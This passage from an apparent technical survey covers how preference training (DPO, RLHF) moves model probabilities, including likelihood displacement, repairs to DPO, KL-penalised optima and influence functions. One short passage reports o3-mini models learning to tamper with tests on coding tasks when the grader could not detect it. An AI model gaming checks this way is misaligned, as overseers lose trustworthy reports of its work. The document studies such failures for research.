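Bareilles and colleagues looked for these effects in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained all six models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and recorded the scores of the chosen and rejected responses before and after each gradient step.

Chosen scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and so did rejected scores. The base models behaved as expected more often than the instruction-tuned ones, but the authors describe that difference as far from robust. They did not compare the direction of each change with the inner products, so the experiment shows that both kinds of reversal happen in ordinary training but does not test the explanation for them.

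### The discovery of likelihood displacement

Arka Pal and colleagues had reported in *Smaug* (2024) that the probabilities of preferred responses fell. They linked the drop to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few changes turn one response into the other, and analysed the case where the two differ by one token. Other researchers blamed limited model capacity, the number of training examples, or the usual step before DPO, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses.

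Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and showed that it occurs without any of these complications. They used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, a question about whether it agreed with a statement, to prefer one single-token answer to another. They repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts for each pair of answers. The table gives the average probability of the preferred answer before training and after its largest drop.

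| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The effect also appeared in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

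Training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it say "Yes". Razin and colleagues explain this with the unembeddings, the vectors a model multiplies by its internal state to score each possible next token. They prove that the tokens whose unembeddings align best with the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's gain most.

A made-up example shows how this can favour the opposite answer. One feature measures how affirmative a word is, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2. Training the model to prefer No to Never pushes it towards affirmative words, because No scores 1 higher than Never. No gains on Never, but Yes gains on both. The opening example of A, B and C works the same way.

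### A predictor based on embeddings

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A language model computes a hidden embedding before it produces each token. If S_y is the sum of these embeddings over the tokens of y, and S_z is the sum for z, then

CHES = S_y · S_z − |S_y|².

The score is the one-step condition with its sign reversed and summed embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall. The derivation treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter and sets some coefficients to one, so the score is an approximation that needs testing.

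Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. In all the models they tried, the log-probability of preferred responses fell more when the group had a higher score, and it rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as a predictor, did not predict the falls, and neither did the similarity of the last hidden embeddings alone.

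In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer. The paper's explanation is that embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each extra token in z tends to increase S_y · S_z.

### Models that learned to refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both or neither were refusals, a reward model broke the tie. The researchers then ran DPO on the resulting pairs.

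Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so the models were mostly trained to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", probability moved from the preferred refusal to compliance. Training only on pairs of non-refusals had the same effect.

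Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Filtering requires discarding most of the data, since refusal rates started to fall again once the researchers kept more than about 15% of it.

### How large the effect is

Later work has found displacement in many other settings. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), far more than developers normally use. The average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the preferred responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. For a preferred response of 100 tokens, a fall of 61 would make the typical token about 46% less likely.

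In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and tracked the probability of every preferred summary over four epochs. Of the summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three, so an early fall was almost never temporary.

Some reports define displacement more loosely. *ACPO* (2026) describes it in models that handle both images and text. Under DPO, the reward of the preferred response rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected response fell to −25. DPO's rewards start at zero when training begins from the reference policy. If it did here, the preferred response was still more likely than at the start, and Razin and colleagues would not count it as displaced.

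### Why it happens

**The DPO loss doesn't determine how probable each response becomes.** Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a minimiser of the loss stays a minimiser if we multiply the probabilities of all compared responses to a prompt by the same factor and give the remainder to responses outside the data. For example, a policy that gives y 20% and z 5% has the same loss as one that gives them 2% and 0.5%. The data determine the ratio between the two probabilities, but their actual values depend on the path of training.

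Pipano and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the KL penalty. They show that DPO's loss also follows from a version of the RLHF problem in which the penalty covers only the compared responses. In this version, a response's penalty is lowest when its probability is 1/e, or 37%, of its reference value. If some response outside the data scores at least as high as the compared ones, every optimum gives each compared response at most 37% of its reference probability. DPO's loss allows such a solution but does not require it.

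**Pairs interfere with each other.** When Kim, Bai and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response and a response with a similar meaning both gained probability. When they took a step on many pairs together, many preferred responses lost probability. They attribute this to spillover between responses with related meanings. Their formula for a single step has no terms for the effect of one response's gradient on another's score, so it cannot predict this spillover or explain Razin and colleagues' results with one prompt, where no other pairs could interfere. Similarity within a pair is enough to cause displacement, though spillover between pairs can make it worse.

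When the preferred and rejected responses begin with the same tokens, the gradient terms for those tokens cancel. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that DPO therefore never directly raises the probability of these tokens, even when the model assigns them low probability, and that it sets no lower limit on the probability of any preferred token.

Lowering one score in a softmax changes all the probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely response moves probability from most other responses to the one that was already most likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and each has a score before the softmax that can change independently. One gradient step of size 1 to lower the third token's log-probability changes these scores by +0.80, +0.15 and −0.95, and the probabilities become 90%, 9% and 1%.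 The second token loses almost half its probability, although the step was meant to lower only the third.

DPO avoids this squeezing when scores are free and answers are single tokens, because the step in favour of y cancels the side effects of the step against z. Once longer responses diverge, their tokens follow different words, so the side effects no longer cancel. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the squeezing in Pythia-410M, with especially severe drops for responses that were already unlikely.

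DPO does not inevitably lower the preferred response's likelihood, although *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that it does. The argument relies on the average log-ratio of reference to trained probability being a KL divergence, which is never negative. That average is over responses drawn at random from the reference policy, whereas preferred responses are a selected group. If the reference policy gives a preferred and a rejected response 50% each and training moves them to 90% and 10%, the average log-ratio of trained to reference probability over random draws is −0.51, even though the preferred response has become more likely.

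### Reward models that keep the wrong order

A separate reward model can also fail to learn a preference in its own training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two public reward models from OpenAssistant. One was trained on three datasets about tasks such as summarising, and the other on the same three plus Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each of the Anthropic comparisons, *SEAL* checked whether each model scored the annotator's choice higher. GPT-4 Turbo also labelled the responses, and the last column covers pairs in which its labels favoured one response.

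| Order before → after training on the comparisons | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong → right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong → wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right → wrong | 8% | 47% |

The paper's main figure, 26%, is the share of pairs on which the trained model still disagreed with annotators, and it is the sum of the last two rows. The abstract applies this figure to pairs on which a language model disagreed with the annotators, but the body calculates it over all pairs.

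Even the 8% that reversed do not contradict the theorem about the score gap, because the second model learned from all 160,800 comparisons together, and for a batch the theorem limits only the total loss. In the 18% that stayed wrong, the gap may well have risen without reaching zero, since Revel and colleagues count only changes of order.

The 26% is also not simply a failure rate. Among the pairs that stayed wrong and for which GPT-4 Turbo gave a preference, it disagreed with the annotator about two thirds of the time, so some of the labels may be mistakes that a good model should not learn. It rated the two responses as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of all pairs. The reward model's two scores were also often close, so a small change could reverse their order. When the researchers reworded a random 1% of the data while trying to preserve the meaning, agreement with annotators dropped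 from 74% to 71%.

### Repairs that act on each step

Several methods try to stop the preferred response from falling during training. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive adds a penalty for letting y drop below its reference probability. If a is the log-ratio of y's probability to its reference value, and b is the same for z, DPO's loss depends on a − b. DPO-Positive replaces this with

a − b − λ · max(0, −a).

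While y is above its reference probability, the penalty is zero and training works as in DPO, so y can lose all the probability it has gained. Below that level, each step moves the parameters along (1 + λ)g_y − g_z, and y's probability rises if (1 + λ)|g_y|² exceeds g_y · g_z. For any given pair, a large enough λ ensures this, but no single λ is large enough for all pairs.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, have the same problem under DPO. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, address it by shrinking the rejected image's gradient. The step moves along g_y − λg_z, which changes y by |g_y|² − λ g_y · g_z. If the inner product is positive, y does not fall as long as

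λ ≤ |g_y|² / (g_y · g_z).

If the inner product is zero or negative, any λ is safe. The method uses the bound when it is below 1 and otherwise leaves DPO's step unchanged.

Both repairs put the other guarantee at risk. The next table applies them to the earlier example with an angle of 20°.

| Step | Change in y | Change in z | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −13 | −31 | +18 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 1, y below reference | +87 | +82 | +6 |
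| DPO-Positive, λ = 5, y below reference | +487 | +533 | −45 |
| Scaled gradient, λ at its bound | 0 | −15 | +15 |
| Scaled gradient, λ at 10% of its bound | +90 | +100 | −10 |

When two responses are similar, a strong push to raise y also raises z, and z can rise more than y. The gap then narrows, which a small DPO step on the pair never causes. Bareilles and colleagues exclude losses like DPO-Positive from their theorems because these losses depend on more than the gap. Keeping λ exactly at the bound prevents the narrowing, because y then stays constant and z cannot rise.

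Fu and colleagues estimate the bound from gradients with respect to the model's output, because computing it exactly increased training time by 72%. They then multiply the estimate by a safety factor, 10% in their main test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gap still grew in their training runs. The modified method beat ordinary Diffusion-DPO in 68% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic measures of image quality, and scored higher than DPO-Positive on all five. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images did about as well on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not on the larger SDXL.

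The guarantee is also narrow because it covers only a small enough step, one image at one noise level, and a pair trained alone. Fu and colleagues trained on batches of 2,048 pairs, where a step that is safe for each pair separately can still make a preferred image less likely because of the other pairs' gradients.

Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, instead uses a penalty that is lowest when a response keeps its reference probability. They prove that preventing displacement requires the penalty's lowest point to be at or above the reference probability, but they have not shown that this is sufficient. In their experiments, preferred summaries still lost probability, though less than under DPO. Only 4.21% of the summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch kept losing probability in every later epoch.

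*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ComPO, a method for using similar pairs instead of discarding them. ComPO makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results into an update. This tests for the desired signs directly, but the combined update may fail the test even if the individual changes passed.

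### When a falling probability is harmless

The preferred responses in the GPT-2 experiment started with a typical probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. No user would ever have seen those exact words, before or after training, so the fall in their probability matters only for what it indicates about similar responses. A fall in the probability of a single-token answer matters in itself, because users see such answers often.

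Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", much of the lost probability went to "yes" and other spellings of the same answer. Similarly, the probability of a particular refusal could fall from 2% to 1% while the total probability of refusing rises from 75% to 90%. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign in that setting.

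The gain in probability can also go to a response outside the training data, which may be better or worse than any response in it. Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to prefer five correct answers to 11 × 12 over five incorrect ones, leaving the model's most likely response out of the data. The correct answers gained probability, but so did the omitted response. Whether this is harmless depends on whether that response was correct.

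Pipano and colleagues' experiment shows that the amount of training matters too. After one epoch of DPO, preferred summaries had already lost probability, yet GPT-4 still preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time. This figure fell to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four. With SquaredPO, it stayed near 51%. The early falls in probability under DPO did no visible damage, but the later ones accompanied a much worse model. This does not prove that displacement caused the decline, since the two loss functions differ in other ways.

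## From a changed reward to a changed policy

Suppose feedback has changed the learned reward as the annotators intended, and the developer retrains the policy on it. The policy as a whole follows the change in the reward, but the probability of a particular response may not, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to 100%.

### The inner-product law

Let r be the reward before the edit and r′ the reward after it. A policy π earns the average reward Σ π(y) · r(y) and pays a penalty C(π) that does not depend on the reward. If π is the best policy for r, and π′ is the best for r′, then:

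- Σ π(y) · r(y) − C(π) ≥ Σ π′(y) · r(y) − C(π′);
- Σ π′(y) · r′(y) − C(π′) ≥ Σ π(y) · r′(y) − C(π).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

Σ (r′(y) − r(y)) · (π′(y) − π(y)) ≥ 0.

So the change in reward and the change in policy have a non-negative inner product. Economists call this the law of supply when r lists prices and π lists the quantities a firm produces. The law has the same proof as the theorem about the score gap and is just as general. It holds with a KL penalty, another penalty or none, even if the network can produce only some of the possible policies.

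If the edit raises the reward of one response and leaves the others unchanged, the sum has a single term, so that response's probability cannot fall. But an edit to a neural reward model usually changes the reward of nearly every response, so the law guarantees only that the average of r′ − r is at least as high under the new policy as under the old one.

The guarantee weakens when training is inexact. If the two policies fall short of their optima by δ₀ and δ₁, raising one response's reward by Δ can lower its probability by up to (δ₀ + δ₁)/Δ. With a combined error of 0.01 and a raise of 0.5, the largest possible drop is 2 percentage points. Because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, the law applies to the sum over all prompts. A response can therefore lose probability on one prompt if larger gains on other prompts offset the loss.

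### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty we can say much more, because the optimum has the closed form introduced earlier. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the derivative of the objective with respect to each of them has to equal the same constant at the optimum:

r(y) − β · (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) = constant.

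Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), up to a common factor. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, this optimum is unique and also gives every response a nonzero probability.

Differentiating the closed form gives the effect of a small edit:

- π(y) changes by π(y) · (1 − π(y)) / β per unit of its own reward;
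- π(y) changes by −π(y) · π(z) / β per unit of the reward of another response z.

A response's probability therefore rises when its own reward rises and falls when another response's reward rises. Together, these effects mean that a small edit raises a response's probability exactly when the change in its reward exceeds the average change across all responses, weighted by their current probabilities.

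For example, take three equally likely responses whose rewards rise by 1, 2 and 0:

| | First response (+1) | Second response (+2) | Third response (+0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After, β = 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| After, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| After, β = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

At β = 1, the first response's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.24 although its reward rose. Only differences between rewards affect the policy, so the edit is equivalent to changes of 0, +1 and −1, which do not raise the first response's reward. The inner-product law still holds, since the edit's average under the policy rises from 1 to 1.58.

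The derivatives do not predict this fall. The first response's reward rises by exactly the average, so the small-edit formula gives a change of zero. For an edit of any size, the closed form gives

π′(y) / π(y) = exp(Δr(y)/β) / average of exp(Δr/β),

where Δr = r′ − r and the average is over the old policy. The exponential gives extra weight to the largest rises, so a response needs a larger rise to gain. At β = 1 it needs more than 1.31, and as β shrinks, the requirement approaches 2, the largest rise of all.

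This formula has the same form as the original optimum, with the old policy in place of the reference policy and the edit in place of the reward. We can therefore find the effect of an edit from the old policy and the edit, without using the old reward.

### One ordered feature

Lattice theory is useful when a feature orders the responses and the developer cares about that feature. It doesn't help with individual responses, because they have no natural order and one response can gain probability only if others lose it.

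Suppose the reward edit Δr depends only on one feature, such as the number of sources a response cites, and never decreases as that feature increases. The edit then multiplies the probability of each feature value by a constant times exp(Δr/β), which also never decreases with the feature. The new distribution therefore dominates the old one in the likelihood-ratio sense, so the feature's mean rises or stays the same. The sign of the change doesn't depend on β or on the shape of the old distribution.

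Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves the case where the feature is the probability that a response is acceptable and the reward equals that probability. RLHF then shifts the distribution of acceptability up on every prompt, and averaging over prompts preserves the shift. Any welfare measure that increases with acceptability therefore rises.

An individual response can still lose probability. In the three-response example, the response whose reward rose by 1 lost probability to one with a higher value of the feature.

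### Several features at once

Gans also considers a reward that mixes acceptability with a spurious feature, which annotators reward but which has no value to users. The upward shift in acceptability then gains an extra factor, the average of exp(spurious bonus/β) among responses with a given acceptability. If unacceptable responses have more of the spurious feature, this factor counteracts the upward shift and can reverse it.

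To see when it wins, suppose responses are good or bad and long or short, and half of them are good. An edit raises the reward by 1 for good responses and by 2 for long ones. At β = 1, the result depends on how the two features go together in the old policy:

| Good, long | Good, short | Bad, long | Bad, short | Share of good responses after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 92% |
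| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 73% |
| 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | 40% |

In the last row, the edit rewards quality but makes good responses rarer, because it also gives a larger bonus for length, which goes mostly to bad responses. By the FKG inequality, if the old policy is log-supermodular in the features, an edit that increases in every feature cannot lower the mean of any feature. The first two policies meet this condition, but the third does not.

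This guarantee holds for every β. When it doesn't apply, the direction can depend on β. In the last row, lowering β to 0.2 raises the share of good responses to 94%, because the policy then concentrates on the few responses that are both good and long.

If the edit is also supermodular in the features, the new policy is log-supermodular too, so the guarantee also applies to the next edit. An edit that is a sum of separate bonuses, one for each feature, meets this condition.

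The required condition also depends on the direction of the edit. A developer who rewards quality and penalises length needs the opposite condition, that quality goes together with brevity. Only a policy in which quality and length are independent satisfies both conditions.

The condition is plausible for length and formatting, which probably go together because a longer answer has more room for headings and lists. It is harder to justify for quality, which probably rises with length and then falls, since answers that are too short leave things out and answers that are too long make the main point hard to find. A relationship of that shape is not log-supermodular over the whole range of lengths, although it may be over the range that the policy usually produces.

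Positive correlations would not settle the question either, for the same reason as with Gaussian beliefs. Formatting and quality may be correlated only because both tend to rise with length. If the developer adds a reward term that holds length nearly fixed, a bonus for formatting can lower quality.

Developers can check the condition by sampling many responses to a prompt and measuring the features. They have to check each prompt separately because the policy shifts probability only among responses to the same prompt. Data pooled across prompts can mislead. For example, if hard questions get longer answers and more mistakes, length and quality may be negatively correlated overall even when they are positively correlated on every question. Gans adds that the features may be correlated differently in deployment than in the preference data.

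### Decisions over many steps

So far the policy has made one choice, a whole response. An agent working on a task makes many choices, and each affects the situations it meets later. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state.

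MDPs have their own monotonicity theorems. Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process*, lists the textbook conditions for states and actions that can each be put in order:

1. The reward rises with the state, whatever the action.
2. From a higher state, the distribution of the next state is higher in the sense of dominance, whatever the action.
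3. The reward is supermodular in state and action, so a higher action gains more reward in a higher state.
4. The probability that the next state exceeds any given threshold is also supermodular in state and action.

Under these conditions, the optimal action rises with the state. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* proves this by working backwards from the last step. The first two conditions make higher states more valuable. The other two then make the long-run value of an action supermodular in state and action, so Topkis's theorem applies with the state as the parameter. If there are only two actions, the optimal policy takes one action below some threshold state and the other above it.

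Krishnamurthy's own theorem weakens the last two conditions using interval dominance. The gain from moving up one action in a higher state only has to be at least α times the gain in a lower state, where α is positive and grows with the action. The same α must work for rewards and transition probabilities, because the proof adds them. In one example with 201 states and three actions, the difference in value between the highest and lowest actions changes sign three times as the state rises, so single crossing fails, but the optimal action still rises with the state.

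Both theorems compare actions in different states under one reward and do not cover what happens when the reward changes. Suppose an agent has two actions and the four conditions hold. Adding a constant bonus to either action preserves all four conditions, but a bonus for the higher action lowers the threshold and a bonus for the lower action raises it.

*Stochastic Comparative Statics in Markov Decision Processes* (Light, 2019) covers changes in rewards. Suppose a reward change raises the optimal action in every state, the new policy takes higher actions in higher states, and higher states and actions both lead to higher next states. Light proves that the expected action then rises in every period. This happens because higher actions now lead to higher states later, where the policy takes higher actions still.

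The first of these premises is itself a claim about how the policy responds. We can derive it with the textbook proof by treating the size of the edit as a third variable. This requires that the reward be supermodular in state, action and edit size together, and that higher actions lead to higher next states. Under these conditions, the edit adds the most value to high states, which makes the actions that lead there more attractive.

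These conditions could suit an agent that decides at each step how many sources to check, but not a language model choosing its next token, because neither the vocabulary nor the set of unfinished texts has a natural order.

The inner-product law needs no order, so it extends to every MDP. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted if later rewards are. The total reward is the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a), which has the same form as before, and the same two inequalities give

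Σ Δr(s, a) · Δd(s, a) ≥ 0.

Raising the reward for one action in one state therefore never makes the agent take that action less often there. If the edit rewards an action in every state, the total number of times the agent takes it cannot fall, but the agent can take it less often in a particular state.

Suppose a coding agent can either run one check and submit its work, which is worth 1, or read the documentation and then run three checks, which is worth 0.5. It chooses the first option. A bonus of 0.5 per check makes the options worth 1.5 and 2, so the agent switches to the second. It now runs three checks instead of one, but it reads the documentation first. A developer who looked only at first steps would conclude that the bonus had made the agent run fewer checks.

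### The KL penalty as an adjustment cost

Gans describes the KL penalty as an adjustment cost, like a firm's cost of changing its prices or workforce. In *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2024) ask when such costs preserve the direction of a response.

In their model, someone starts at the best choice for the old parameter. The parameter then rises, and moving away from the old choice is costly. The objective without the cost satisfies Milgrom and Shannon's conditions, quasisupermodularity and single crossing. The cost only has to be minimally monotone, which means that cancelling all the upward moves in an adjustment, or all the downward ones, never raises its cost. Under these assumptions, some new optimum is at least as high as the old choice.

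The proof takes the join of the old choice and any new optimum. By the usual argument, the join is at least as good as that optimum before costs. Its cost is also no higher, because it removes the downward moves. The join is therefore optimal, and it is at least as high as the old choice. The cost need not be convex or continuous. For instance, a penalty on the squared distance from the old weights qualifies, so fine-tuning a reward model from its old weights would not invalidate a guarantee from Topkis's theorem if the other conditions held.

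Their second theorem is a general form of the le Chatelier principle, which economists use to compare short-run and long-run responses. It requires the cost to be fully monotone, meaning that moving any one coordinate closer to its old value never raises the cost. Some optimal short-run choice then lies between the old choice and the long-run choice, which is optimal without the cost. In RLHF, this would mean that a penalised policy moves in the same direction as an unpenalised one, but not as far.

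Whether the KL penalty meets these conditions depends on how we describe policies. Dekel and colleagues test it for probability distributions over ordered outcomes, which form a lattice under dominance. They find that KL divergence is minimally monotone but not monotone. Their counterexample can be read as three policies over responses of low, medium and high quality:

| | Low | Medium | High | KL divergence from the reference |
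|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Nearer policy | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.54 |
| Farther policy | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% | 0.36 |

The last policy dominates the middle one, so by that ordering it is farther from the reference policy. But its KL divergence from the reference is lower, because it keeps some of the medium responses that the middle policy drops.

The first theorem therefore applies when a single feature orders the responses and the edit increases with it. To apply it, we take the old policy as the starting point and the edit as the whole reward. The conclusion is the same as the closed form's, but the theorem also covers other minimally monotone penalties, for which there may be no closed form.

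The second theorem doesn't apply, but its conclusion still holds in this case. Lowering β multiplies the probabilities by a further increasing function of the feature, so the feature's distribution keeps moving up as the penalty weakens. Individual responses have no such guarantee. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy strongly favours the first:

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward |
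|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 |
| β = 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 0.83 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% | 1.94 |

As β falls, the average reward keeps rising, but the probability of the middle response first rises and then falls below its starting value. A developer who tested this reward with a strong penalty would therefore predict the wrong sign for the change in that probability under a weak penalty. A short training run could lead to the same error because it moves the policy less.

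Repeated training has this effect even if β never changes. Some developers train in rounds and use each round's policy as the reference for the next. With the same reward each time, n rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/n. In this example, the middle response's probability would rise for two rounds at β = 1, and by the fifth round it would be lower than at the start.

### Jumps at ties

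None of these results limits how far the policy moves. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) argues that a tiny change in the reward can change the optimal policy completely. Xu models text generation as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always picks a token with the highest long-run value. If two tokens tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one the only best choice.

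Suppose the policy splits its probability evenly among m tied tokens. An edit that favours one of them moves (m − 1)/m of the probability to that token at once, which is 90% for ten tokens. The long-run values barely change, because if no reward changes by more than ε, no value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

Xu uses this to explain why small bonuses can have large effects. If a reward only measures correctness, all correct answers tie, whether they are in free text or a structured format and whether their derivations are short or long. A slight bonus for the format or a slight penalty for length then breaks the tie. The resulting jump is surprisingly large, but it is in the direction of the edit, as the inner-product law requires.

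Some of the paper's evidence concerns large edits instead. In one case, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to cheat on coding tasks when the grader could not detect test tampering, but not when a stronger grader penalised it. The two graders give very different rewards for cheating, so a large change in behaviour does not require a tie.

Regularisation removes the jumps in theory. If the objective includes a bonus for entropy (a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability) with weight α, Xu proves that the share of probability that moves in any state is at most

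ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

The same bound holds for a per-token KL penalty, with β in place of α. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that subtracting the KL divergence is the same as adding entropy plus the average of log π_ref. The log π_ref term acts as an extra reward that the edit doesn't change, so it cancels from the comparison.

A policy that changes continuously with the reward can still seem to jump. Suppose two responses have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, and one then gets a bonus of 0.01. Its probability rises from 50% to 52% at β = 0.1, to 73% at β = 0.01 and to more than 99.99% at β = 0.001. The discount factor makes the bound even weaker over long texts. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, a reward change of 0.001 per token could move half the probability in some state.

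Near-ties matter most when the reward model gives different scores to equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models are highly oversensitive in this way, even though they are good at telling good responses from bad ones. The paper groups similar scores together, which led to better policies but may slow learning. The resulting exact ties are harmless under a KL penalty, because tied responses keep the same proportions relative to one another as in the reference policy.

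This protection depends on the policy being able to assign any probabilities to its outputs. A real network can produce only some policies, and two very different ones may be equally good even with a penalty, so a small edit to the reward could again make the policy jump. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward itself pushes policies to collapse onto a few outputs, and that a KL penalty only opposes this push and needs careful tuning.

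*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how far a restricted policy can depart from the closed form. Its reward distinguishes only valid outputs from invalid ones, so the closed form would keep all valid outputs in their reference proportions, however small β is. The trained policies were bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. At β = 0.02, 99.6% of their outputs were valid on average, but their probability was concentrated on very few of the valid outputs. Matching the target distribution would have required moving 70% of the trained policy's probability, compared with 36% for the closest bigram policy the researchers found. The share of valid outputs rose, as the inner-product law predicts when the reward has more weight relative to the penalty, but the law does not determine which valid outputs the policy keeps producing.

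## Forecasting the direction from measurements

A developer who cannot prove which way feedback will move a model can still measure the model's sensitivities and calculate the direction from them. The theorems in earlier sections use only the signs of certain quantities and cover every model that meets their conditions. A forecast also needs the measured sizes of those quantities, and it applies to just one change to one model.

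### Influence functions

Statisticians estimate the effect of one observation on a fitted model with an influence function. If a training example gets a small extra weight ε, any quantity f that depends smoothly on the parameters changes by about

−ε · (gradient of f)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the example's loss),

where H is the Hessian of the training loss. For a Bradley-Terry comparison, the gradient of the loss is −a · d, in the notation used earlier for the score gap. The formula then becomes ε · a · eᵀH⁻¹d, where e is the gradient of f. This is Bareilles and colleagues' formula for the gap with e in place of the first d, so its sign is no longer guaranteed and the developer has to calculate it.

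Inverting H is the hard part. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B into a reward model by training a small add-on with 42 million parameters. Even for the add-on alone, H has about 1.8 quadrillion entries, so they approximate its inverse with DataInf, which replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses. Each training example contributes the matrix λI + vvᵀ, where v is the gradient of its loss and λ is a positive constant. These matrices are easy to invert, and computing the result requires only inner products between gradients. Min and colleagues also compress each gradient to about 65,000 numbers. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took 92 seconds.

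Averaging the inverses can reverse a sign. Suppose a model has two weights, λ is 1, and three training examples have the gradients (3, 3), (1, −1) and (1, −1). The inverse of the average matrix has off-diagonal entries of −0.14, so pushing the first weight up lowers the second. The average of the inverses has off-diagonal entries of +0.06, so DataInf would predict a rise. This happens because DataInf limits each example's influence, while the large gradient dominates the true average.

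### Tests on reward models

To test their estimates, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. They ranked the comparisons by estimated effect on the loss for a separate set of pairs in which annotators had chosen a concise, helpful answer. A flipped comparison ranked as more harmful than an unflipped one 80% of the time. In a similar test with labels that favoured sycophantic answers, the figure was 71%. Other scoring methods, such as the model's own uncertainty, reached about 60%.

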